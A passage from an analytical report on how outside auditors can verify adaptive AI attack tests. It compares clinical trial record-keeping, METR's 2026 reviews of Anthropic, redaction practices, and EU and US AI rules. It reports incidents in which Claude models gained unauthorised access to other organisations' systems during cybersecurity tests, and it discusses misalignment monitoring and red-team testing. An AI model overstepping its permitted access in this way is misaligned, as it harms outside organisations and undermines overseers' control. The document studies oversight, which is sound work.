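The share of entries corrected does not show how much the corrections matter. In the 200-request example, correcting 1.1% of the tester's roughly 9,700 attempts would change about 107 of them, while the published result depends on only 12 successes. A correction rate that would hardly affect the average blood pressure in a large trial could greatly change a low attack success rate.

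FDA endorsed a more selective approach, risk-based monitoring, in 2013. Under E6(R3), the sponsor identifies the data and procedures that matter most to patients' safety and the trial's conclusions, and concentrates its checks there. Monitors can compare samples of entries with the source and take larger samples if they find problems. Statisticians can also check all hospitals' data together for missing values, outliers or an "unexpected lack of variability", such as nearly identical blood pressure in every patient at one hospital, which would justify a visit there.

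AI tests differ from clinical trials because a computer can do most of the source checking. With matching call IDs and hashes, an auditor could compare all 9,700 attempts with the provider's log in minutes, so sampling would save little time. Risk-based checking makes more sense for the judge's verdicts, which people have to read. The human labelling described earlier already does this by concentrating on flagged and high-scoring responses and sampling the rest.

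### Who can see patients' data

E6(R3) requires the protocol or another agreement to give monitors, auditors and government inspectors direct access to source records. Patients agree to this access when they join a trial, but not to public access to their medical notes, so other researchers see less of the records.

Since 2016, the European Medicines Agency has published clinical reports from companies' applications under its Policy 0070. Companies anonymise the patients and may propose to black out commercially confidential passages, with a reason for each, and the agency decides whether to accept. Readers can check the methods and many of the results, but they cannot repeat the analysis without the underlying data.

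Researchers who want individual patient data usually apply through a platform such as Vivli or Yale University's YODA Project. They submit a research plan and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. They often have to work in a secure online environment, from which they can export results but not patients' records. Yale decides whether to approve requests for Johnson & Johnson's data, so the company cannot turn down a researcher because it expects criticism.

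Sponsors can keep the reports of their own audits more private than other records. E6(R3) says regulators should not routinely request these reports, to preserve the audits' independence and value, but may do so when they suspect serious violations or during legal proceedings. The underlying records remain open to inspection in any case. An AI developer could reasonably ask for the same treatment of its internal critiques, provided it gave the auditor the transcripts.

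### What would carry over to an AI test

Some trial practices need little change, while others depend on conditions that AI tests lack.

| Trial practice | Possible equivalent in an AI test | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol with dated amendments | Request list, stopping rule and judge prompt, with a dated reason for each change | Well |
| Log of people screened | Requests that the tester considered and dropped, with reasons | Well |
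| Randomisation list | Order of requests, and the attacker assigned to each | Well |
| Outcome committee that does not know the treatment | Human reviewers who do not know which model or attack produced a response | Well, unless the response identifies the model |
| Interim results restricted to a committee | Running success count hidden from staff who can change the test | Partly, because the attacker has to see each response |
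| Certificate of analysis for each drug shipment | Model identifier, settings and time of each call | Partly, because a hosted model can change under the same name |
| Secure access to patients' data | Supervised access to harmful transcripts | Partly, because the auditor has to read the harmful part |

The REMAP-CAP team made two major decisions about its immune drugs in just over a year, few enough to discuss individually and record in minutes. An attacker model selects what to try next thousands of times in one run, too often for a committee to approve each choice, so the transcript has to serve as the record of those choices. People make far fewer decisions about an AI test, such as pausing it, replacing a faulty judge or discarding a configuration. Testers could record those as a monitoring board does, with the date, the reason, the people involved and the results they had seen.

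Hosted AI models can change during an evaluation, whereas the drug in a trial stays much the same from month to month and the manufacturer tests each batch. The change in steroid use during REMAP-CAP is a closer parallel to a change in the model, since it altered patients' chances regardless of which trial drug they received. Suppose a tester runs one attacker in the first week and another in the second, and the provider tightens its safeguards in between. The second attacker will look weaker even if it is just as good. Alternating between the two attackers throughout would expose both to the same changes.

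Inspectors of drug trials have legal powers, and a company that refuses them access puts its drug's approval at risk. An outside auditor of an AI test often depends on the consent of the tester and the provider. This makes the E6(R3) practice of agreeing on access before the trial especially useful for AI tests. The tester could write into the protocol which records the auditor will see, for how long, and what happens if the provider refuses to release its log. A written promise is weaker than an inspector's powers, but a reader could see if the tester broke it.

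Redaction works less well for AI tests than for clinical trials, although AI companies use it too. Removing a patient's name usually leaves the blood pressure readings intact, but removing working ransomware from a transcript removes what the judge scored. A secure environment like those used for patient data would let the auditor read the full response without taking a copy. It would not protect against an auditor who remembers a short but dangerous instruction, so for some subjects the choice of auditor would matter more than the software.

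The draft of E20 also gives exploratory trials more freedom than confirmatory ones, which test whether a drug works. An exploratory trial can change more often, and its protocol may describe general principles instead of exact rules, because a separate trial will usually check the findings. A tester could likewise begin by letting people and attacker models try anything, and keep simple records of what worked. The tester could then choose a fixed attacker, judge and budget, register the protocol, and run the test on 200 new requests. Only the second test would support a claim about how often attacks succeed, so the strictest record-keeping could start there.

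## Confidential evidence: METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic

Supervised access lets an auditor read records that the public cannot see, but readers of the audit must trust the auditor's account. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published two reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 on very different terms. Although the reviews cover far more than adaptive tests, including staffing, computing power and the monitoring of models inside the company, they show what readers can check when records exist but stay private.

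### One document, no redactions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report*, its own assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and kept a fuller internal version. A long chapter covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The chapter's argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

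In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They worked only from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved some of its methodology, but changed no conclusions.

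Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on good safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

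"No redactions" applies only to the text of the review, not to the evidence behind it. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public Risk Report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore know how the examples affected METR's view, but cannot judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. In summarizing a staff survey, for example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and someone with only the summary would have had little chance of noticing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated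 R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR saw much more for its next review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

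METR reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of this evidence, which also includes forecasts for a future model. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

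METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is even less certain.

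METR found other evidence more informative than the index, which outsiders can argue about. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR. It said the material was confidential and could help rival developers make faster progress. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on that material.

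The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see which parts of the argument rest on hidden evidence, but they cannot weigh that evidence. METR warns that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was redacted, and acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

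The public depends more on METR because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. One trustworthy person could check a simple count, such as 12 successes, for everyone else. But another expert might draw a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence, and outside experts can't see the redacted documents to assess them.

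METR had worked under a third arrangement in September for a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

| | September: Mythos 5.1 | October: misalignment | November: AI-accelerated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days of API access | The internal Risk Report | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks |
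| Anthropic's rights over the text | Review and edit | Veto or redact | Redact non-public information |
| Outcome | METR approved the final text | No redactions | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to a review's value. The November assessment lost far more evidence to redaction than the October one, but METR started with far more evidence, and readers learned more from what remained.

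### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Redaction can also change how a published sentence reads without making it false. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private Risk Report, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

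METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research accelerated by AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. However, it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

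An attack tester could mislead readers in the same way. If 19 of 200 requests succeeded (9.5%), the tester could accurately report an observed success rate "below 10%", even though the 95% confidence interval extends to about 14%. An auditor allowed to publish only one sentence about a private log should insist that it include both the estimate and the confidence interval.

### Arguments over how much to withhold

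Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company wants to keep some information about its safety work confidential. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic therefore wants to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

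The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a team of six people who can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They also have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are better than those of the October review. But a company that gives up its veto can still keep the right to redact, which may prevent an evaluator from publishing the reasons for a conclusion.

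Companies can also point to the risk of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Every auditor who holds a copy of a secret adds a place from which it can be stolen. That is a good reason for auditors to read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, but a much weaker reason to refuse them access.

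Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They accept that many details are legitimately confidential. They also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, as long as companies cannot use it to influence the conclusions.

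Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to relying on an evaluator's private judgement at all. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense, because it has no settled methods and companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers trying to develop such methods need to see the evidence and argue over it, and they cannot learn from the mistakes of a team that reads it in private.

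Cotra's argument is strong for broad judgements about risk, like those in both METR reviews. It applies less to a claim such as "exactly 12 of these 200 requests succeeded", because the tester can fix the decision rule beforehand and an auditor can check the count in private. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is also weaker for such claims. A forecast of a future model's abilities might well help another developer, but that developer would learn very little about how to train a model from the time of each attempt, the judge's score and the reason for stopping. A tester who withholds a whole attack log as a trade secret should have to identify which fields contain trade secrets.

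### Matching the secrecy to the reason

Testers have at least four reasons to keep parts of an attack test private, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | Suitable remedies | What readers still cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Design of the target's safeguards | Redaction log, with delayed release | The evidence itself, until release |
| Hazardous attack text | Working ransomware and the prompt that produced it | Secure reading room | Whether each response deserved its verdict |
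| Reusable test items | The 200 requests and the attacker's instructions | Published hashes, then release when the test is retired | Whether the requests were really harmful, until release |
| Personal data | Real users' conversations that a tester turned into scenarios | Sampling by the auditor, with names removed | Records outside the sample |

#### Redaction logs and delayed release

A redaction log lists what a company removed and why. METR's table of evidence is close to one. For the 200-request example, an entry might record that the tester withheld the design of a safeguard as a trade secret, that the auditor read it, and that the claim about which safeguards were active depends on it. The entry should also record whether the withheld evidence supports or weakens the company's case, as METR did for the monitoring examples. Otherwise, a company could remove everything that weakened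 its case and accurately describe each item as confidential.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. The November assessment includes the same kind of statement, but a much less reassuring one. Readers could tell the two situations apart only because METR was allowed to describe the redactions.

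Many trade secrets lose their value over time. A forecast for an unreleased model is less useful to competitors once anyone can test the model, so the log could give a date for releasing the forecast or reconsidering the redaction. By then, however, the provider may have retired the target model, and nobody could replay the recorded inputs. Where possible, the tester should release the inputs while the target model is still available, even if other records have to wait.

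#### Reading rooms

Working ransomware may stay dangerous for years, so delayed release doesn't suit it. An auditor can instead read it in a secure room or on a supervised computer, under controls like those for patient data. Most of the roughly 9,700 attempts in the example are refusals, so the tester could publish the scores, times and stopping reasons for every attempt and restrict the text of the few that came close to succeeding. The prompts that worked should be restricted too, since they might work on another model.

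Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They propose having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share even that way. Because AI scanners have missed many faults in test transcripts, an auditor using such summaries would still want to compare some of them with the originals.

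#### Hashes for tests that will run again

If a tester publishes its 200 requests, developers can train their models to refuse those particular requests, and later scores will look better than they should. Publishing the transcripts of an adaptive test would also reveal the attacker's tactics. The tester can instead publish a hash of the request list, as it would for a registered protocol, and release the list when it retires the test.

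The hash prevents the tester from swapping the requests unnoticed, but it does not show that the requests were any good. To give readers some idea of their quality, the tester could publish 20 randomly chosen requests each year and replace them with new ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found faults in an earlier benchmark from just ten requests.

#### Sampling by the auditor

Sampling limits how many people's conversations an auditor has to read. The auditor has to choose the sample, since a company could otherwise pick records it knows are harmless. The tester should commit to hashes of all the records before the auditor chooses, so that it cannot alter a record after learning which ones the auditor wants.

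A purely random sample is a poor way to check rare successes. A sample of 300 of the 9,700 attempts would include, on average, only 0.37 of the 12 successes, so the auditor should also read all 12.

The list the auditor draws from must also be complete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search for those transcripts had missed a set in which models also had internet access. The company discovered the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

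The fourth incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so an auditor sampling from them could not have found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review, and Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The episode also suggests that preparing records for an outsider can expose gaps before the outsider has read anything.

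### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a short way to tell how deeply an auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
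| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can also rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

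The proposed access could include a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the audit's scope and the level it aims for. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, which would do such audits.

The paper appeared before METR's autumn reviews and does not grade them. The October review looks like AAL-1 at most by the paper's descriptions, because METR relied on a single document from the company. The November assessment has features of AAL-2, including the interviews and the wide range of internal data. But Anthropic supplied most of that data, and nothing METR has published suggests that it could have ruled out deliberate deception.

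For an attack test, an auditor working only from the tester's transcripts would be near the bottom of the scale. An auditor who also had the provider's call log would be higher, but probably still couldn't rule out deception by a developer that hosts the model it tests.

The levels describe the auditor's confidence, but a reader may be able to verify much less. An audit could reach AAL-2 while publishing almost none of its evidence. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. An audit report should therefore state its level and which findings an outsider could check.

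### Requests for the full report

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but considers them acceptable in exchange for having it at all. In the same post, he urges the US Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoenaing Anthropic if necessary. On 27 November, a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report.

Published hashes would help if a legislature or a second auditor did get access to the confidential evidence. If an evaluator publishes a hash of its unredacted report on the day it releases the redacted one, anyone who later receives the full text can confirm that nobody has revised it since. The evaluator could do the same for each document it relied on, which matters most when its staff read the documents on the company's computers and left without copies. If a random number were added to each file before hashing, the hashes would give competitors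 no useful information.

The company would also have to keep the documents. To obtain them, the committee or the second auditor needs the company's consent or a legal power to demand records, because a hash does not oblige the company to hand them over.

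## What evaluation standards and AI laws require

An auditor can insist on seeing a test's records only if a contract gives access or a rule requires the tester to keep and show them, and few rules do. The most detailed list of records is in a voluntary guide that excludes attack tests. The laws that cover attack tests mostly require descriptions and summaries.

### The International Network's guide

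The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the EU. Its July 2026 guide is for third-party evaluators, outsiders who test a developer's model. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often a judge model) grades the answers.

The guide calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and tells evaluators to keep the full logs. The table applies the guide's main recommendations to the example of 12 successes on 200 harmful requests.

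| Record in the guide | In the 200-request test | What an auditor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Task logs, with the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment | Every prompt to the target and every reply | Attempt numbers, branch points and stopping reasons |
| Judge logs | The judge's verdict on each reply | Whether the attacker saw the verdict |
| Model version, provider and code commit | Identity of the target and of the scaffold's code | Changes the provider made during the run |
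| Settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration | Sampling settings, judge prompt and cutoff | The date on which the tester chose them |
| Purpose of each run and its relation to other runs | Which runs were for debugging and which produced the 12 successes | Evidence that no run is missing |
| Settings tried and discarded, with reasons for the final choice | Earlier versions of the attacker and the judge prompt | Evidence that the list is complete |

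The last two rows would help an auditor spot a tester who ran ten versions of an attacker and published the most convenient result. But the tester assigns the labels and could relabel a disappointing final run as debugging. Preregistering the protocol makes this harder, and the guide's glossary describes preregistration as best practice.

Under the guide, evaluators should also record whether the target's safeguards were on, any jailbreaks they used and what effect these had. If evaluators improve their prompts between runs, by hand or with a language model, they should note each change, the reason for it and how it affected the results. Rewriting prompts like this is an adaptive process, so this is the closest the guide comes to describing an attacker's history.

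Evaluators should also use separate data for tuning and for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. With 200 requests, that might mean four for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the true success rate were 6%, evaluators would expect about three successes among the 46, and would see none about 6% of the time. When the attack success rate is low, it would be better to tune the attacker on a separate list and keep all 200 requests for the final run.

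#### Tests outside its scope

The guide excludes red-team testing, even where software can automate it, as with refusal tests. It also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and evaluations of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to agent evaluations. The 200-request test and most tests run with Petri are therefore out of scope.

These exclusions are reasonable for a first guide, since new evaluators are expected to begin with automated tests. However, the guide leaves out the tests whose original records an outsider most needs.

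The guide also assumes that the evaluator is honest. It warns that poor record-keeping can produce conclusions that third parties cannot verify, but it does not call for anyone other than the evaluator to hold a copy of the log or keep a second one. It sets no retention period and names no one with a right to inspect the log.

Evaluators with little money may be unable to do everything in the guide, and the Network does not say what they should do first. Storing text is so cheap that even these evaluators can keep every attempt and save money on reading them instead.

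### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

The Network based its guide on draft voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI released the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's July guide cites the initial draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

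AI 800-2 has a broader scope than the Network's guide because it covers both language models and agents. The Network refers readers to it for more detail on model settings, scoring and code versions, and on problems specific to agents, such as designing scaffolds and sandboxes.

The draft covers only automated benchmarks, but a benchmark can have an adaptive part. τ-Bench Airline has 50 fixed tasks, but a simulated customer responds to whatever the agent writes. Such a test seems to fall within the draft's scope. An attack test with a fixed list of requests is harder to classify, because the list resembles a benchmark and the attacker's behaviour resembles red teaming. NIST says CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, which could settle the question.

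Zhao and colleagues point out that another NIST draft, AI 300-1 on documentation, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. In an attack test, the target usually includes safeguards around the model, such as a filter that blocks suspicious prompts. An auditor with complete documentation of the model would still not know which version of the filter was running, and replacing the filter could change the attack's success rate even if the model stayed the same.

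### Audit cards

Even with a complete log, readers of an audit need to know who did it and on what terms. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of this context, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. A card has six parts:

- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background.
- **What:** the system and the purpose of the evaluation, and what would make the result out of date.
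- **How:** the procedure and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access:** the auditors' access to the system, and their time, computing power and funding.
- **Integrity:** how the auditors were chosen and paid.
- **Review:** any independent review, and how to request a correction.

Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. "Integrity" here concerns conflicts of interest, not whether someone altered a log.

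The team scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each part, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluators' work, so an evaluator could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed the methods and explaining why.

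The 20 reports earned only three points for integrity in total, all of them in reports by developers. The low average is partly to be expected, because many of the reports were developers' own papers about their models and had no outside auditor to choose or pay. However, the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute all scored zero as well.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic does much better by this measure, because it discloses METR's access, the terms of payment and Anthropic's right to redact.

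For a test of a hosted model, the most useful entry may be the one that states when a result goes out of date. Staufer and colleagues' examples of what can outdate a result are substantial further training and changes to the system's components. The tester in the 200-request example could write that the 6% figure no longer applies once the provider replaces the safeguards, so that readers know to check for such a change before relying on it.

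An audit card complements a transcript but cannot replace it, because two auditors could fill in identical cards even if one had read a log with 500 attempts missing. The proposal leaves the details of each kind of evaluation to other work. A card for an attack test would therefore need extra entries for the attempt budget, the stopping rule and whether the auditor compared the transcripts with the provider's log.

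### EU rules for high-risk systems

Article 12 of the EU AI Act concerns logs from AI systems in use. It requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit (Annex III) and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I).

Under the original law, these duties would have started in August 2026 for most Annex III uses and in August 2027 for Annex I products. Amendments in July 2026 postponed them, and Zhao and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

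Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system's logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 21 lets authorities request access to them. By comparison, clinical trial files in the EU must be kept for 25 years.

The system logs that Article 12 covers could help an auditor, although the article does not require testers to log their evaluations. Suppose a tester attacks a recruitment system that employers are already using. The system's log might record each call from the tester's account, giving the auditor a second record to compare with the transcripts. The auditor would have to request the log within six months, unless the provider kept it longer, and it might contain only times and event types, not the text of the prompts.

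Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include the testing procedures, the metrics, and dated and signed test logs and reports. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. This is a strong rule by the standards of AI law, but a signature on a test log only shows who vouched for it and doesn't establish that the log is complete. Annex IV also doesn't specify how detailed a test log must be, so a spreadsheet containing only 200 verdicts might qualify, even though an auditor could not rescore any of them.

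#### The logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to help providers carry out the Act's logging duties. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues still described logging guidance as being in draft.

If the European Commission formally recognises a finished European standard under the Act, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An auditor would then have a more precise text to cite. But both standards concern AI systems in operation, and even when finished they would not define a log format for attack tests.

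Other drafts have similar limits. Zhao and colleagues found no draft that specifies which records would let an auditor settle a particular claim. One draft, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, covers how AI agents get permission to act. It requires tamper-evident audit records, but its seven minimum fields include only the action an agent requested, not the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient.

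In an attack test, the equivalent would be a signed record that the attacker sent a message, without the message.

### EU rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. Unlike the Network's guide, this duty clearly covers attack tests.

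The Act gives little detail on what the documentation must contain. Much of it is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

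#### Reproducibility

The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is sound under the test conditions, and external validity if that result carries over to other conditions. The code treats an evaluation as reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, methods, computer code and conditions.

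An adaptive test has no fixed set of inputs to reuse, but a developer could still argue that its results are consistent if several runs give similar success rates. Similar rates would support a general claim about the model, but a tester who saw 17 successes and published 12 could still pass this consistency check. The code's other documentation rules are more useful for a claim about one run.

#### Documentation and samples

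Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. For each relevant evaluation, the report describes the tasks, the scoring, the results and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It also describes the access and resources evaluators had, which covers part of what an audit card would contain.

The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any other samples that materially affect the understanding of the risk. If the AI Office asks, the developer must also supply a larger random sample.

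Five samples are more informative if each is a complete request history rather than a single attempt. In the 200-request example, if the developer draws five of its roughly 9,700 attempts, the chance of including any of the 12 successes is about 0.6%. With five complete histories, each containing up to 50 attempts, the chance is about 27%. Complete histories would also show how the attacker adapted, so the AI Office should ask for them. Whichever it requests, the developer should supply the 12 successes under the rule on samples that affect the understanding of the risk.

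The developer also draws the random samples itself, rather than committing to hashes of the records and letting the AI Office choose.

#### Retention and access

Signatories to the code keep certain documentation for at least ten years after releasing the model, including a detailed description of the evaluations and their results. The code does not clearly require them to keep every transcript that long. A developer could therefore keep a careful description of its judge but delete the responses after a year, and nobody could then check the judge's verdicts.

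The code generally calls for independent external evaluators as well as internal ones. A developer can go without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, but doesn't set it as a minimum. METR had 10 business days of API access for its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1.

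After release, signatories also give suitable outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for good-faith testing. These commitments help outsiders run new tests but do not entitle them to the developer's records of earlier tests.

Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers. An auditor working for the Commission's AI Office could therefore request a complete attack log, while an unaffiliated researcher would have to rely on what the developer published.

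### Third-party audits under US state law

Illinois has gone further than the EU in requiring regular outside audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the state's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. The law also covers access to the audit results, their retention and their publication. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill, so it is not a neutral source on how well they will work.

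SB 315 also requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The depth of an audit may depend on what the developer promises in that framework. If it promises only to run attack tests before release, an auditor could confirm this from a dated report. But if it promises not to release a model that complies with more than 5% of a set of requests within 50 attempts, the auditor would need records of every attempt and verdict. Developers could therefore make their audits easier by making vaguer promises.

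An annual audit may also come too late to replay the test. An auditor who arrives 11 months afterward could find that the target is no longer available, and would have to work from the stored responses.

California and Virginia have focused on auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Licensing can exclude auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but licensed auditors still cannot check unrecorded attempts.

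An earlier Californian law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and some other sensitive information, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This useful rule resembles the redaction log suggested earlier for attack tests. However, it covers only information removed from the published documents, so it would not apply to transcripts that a developer never included in them.

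The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set a broader duty. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Even the original wording would have suited fixed tests better than adaptive ones, because a description can let someone repeat an attack without including what happened the first time.

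### The White House accord

The most recent federal step is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the controls work, hires an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and has an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

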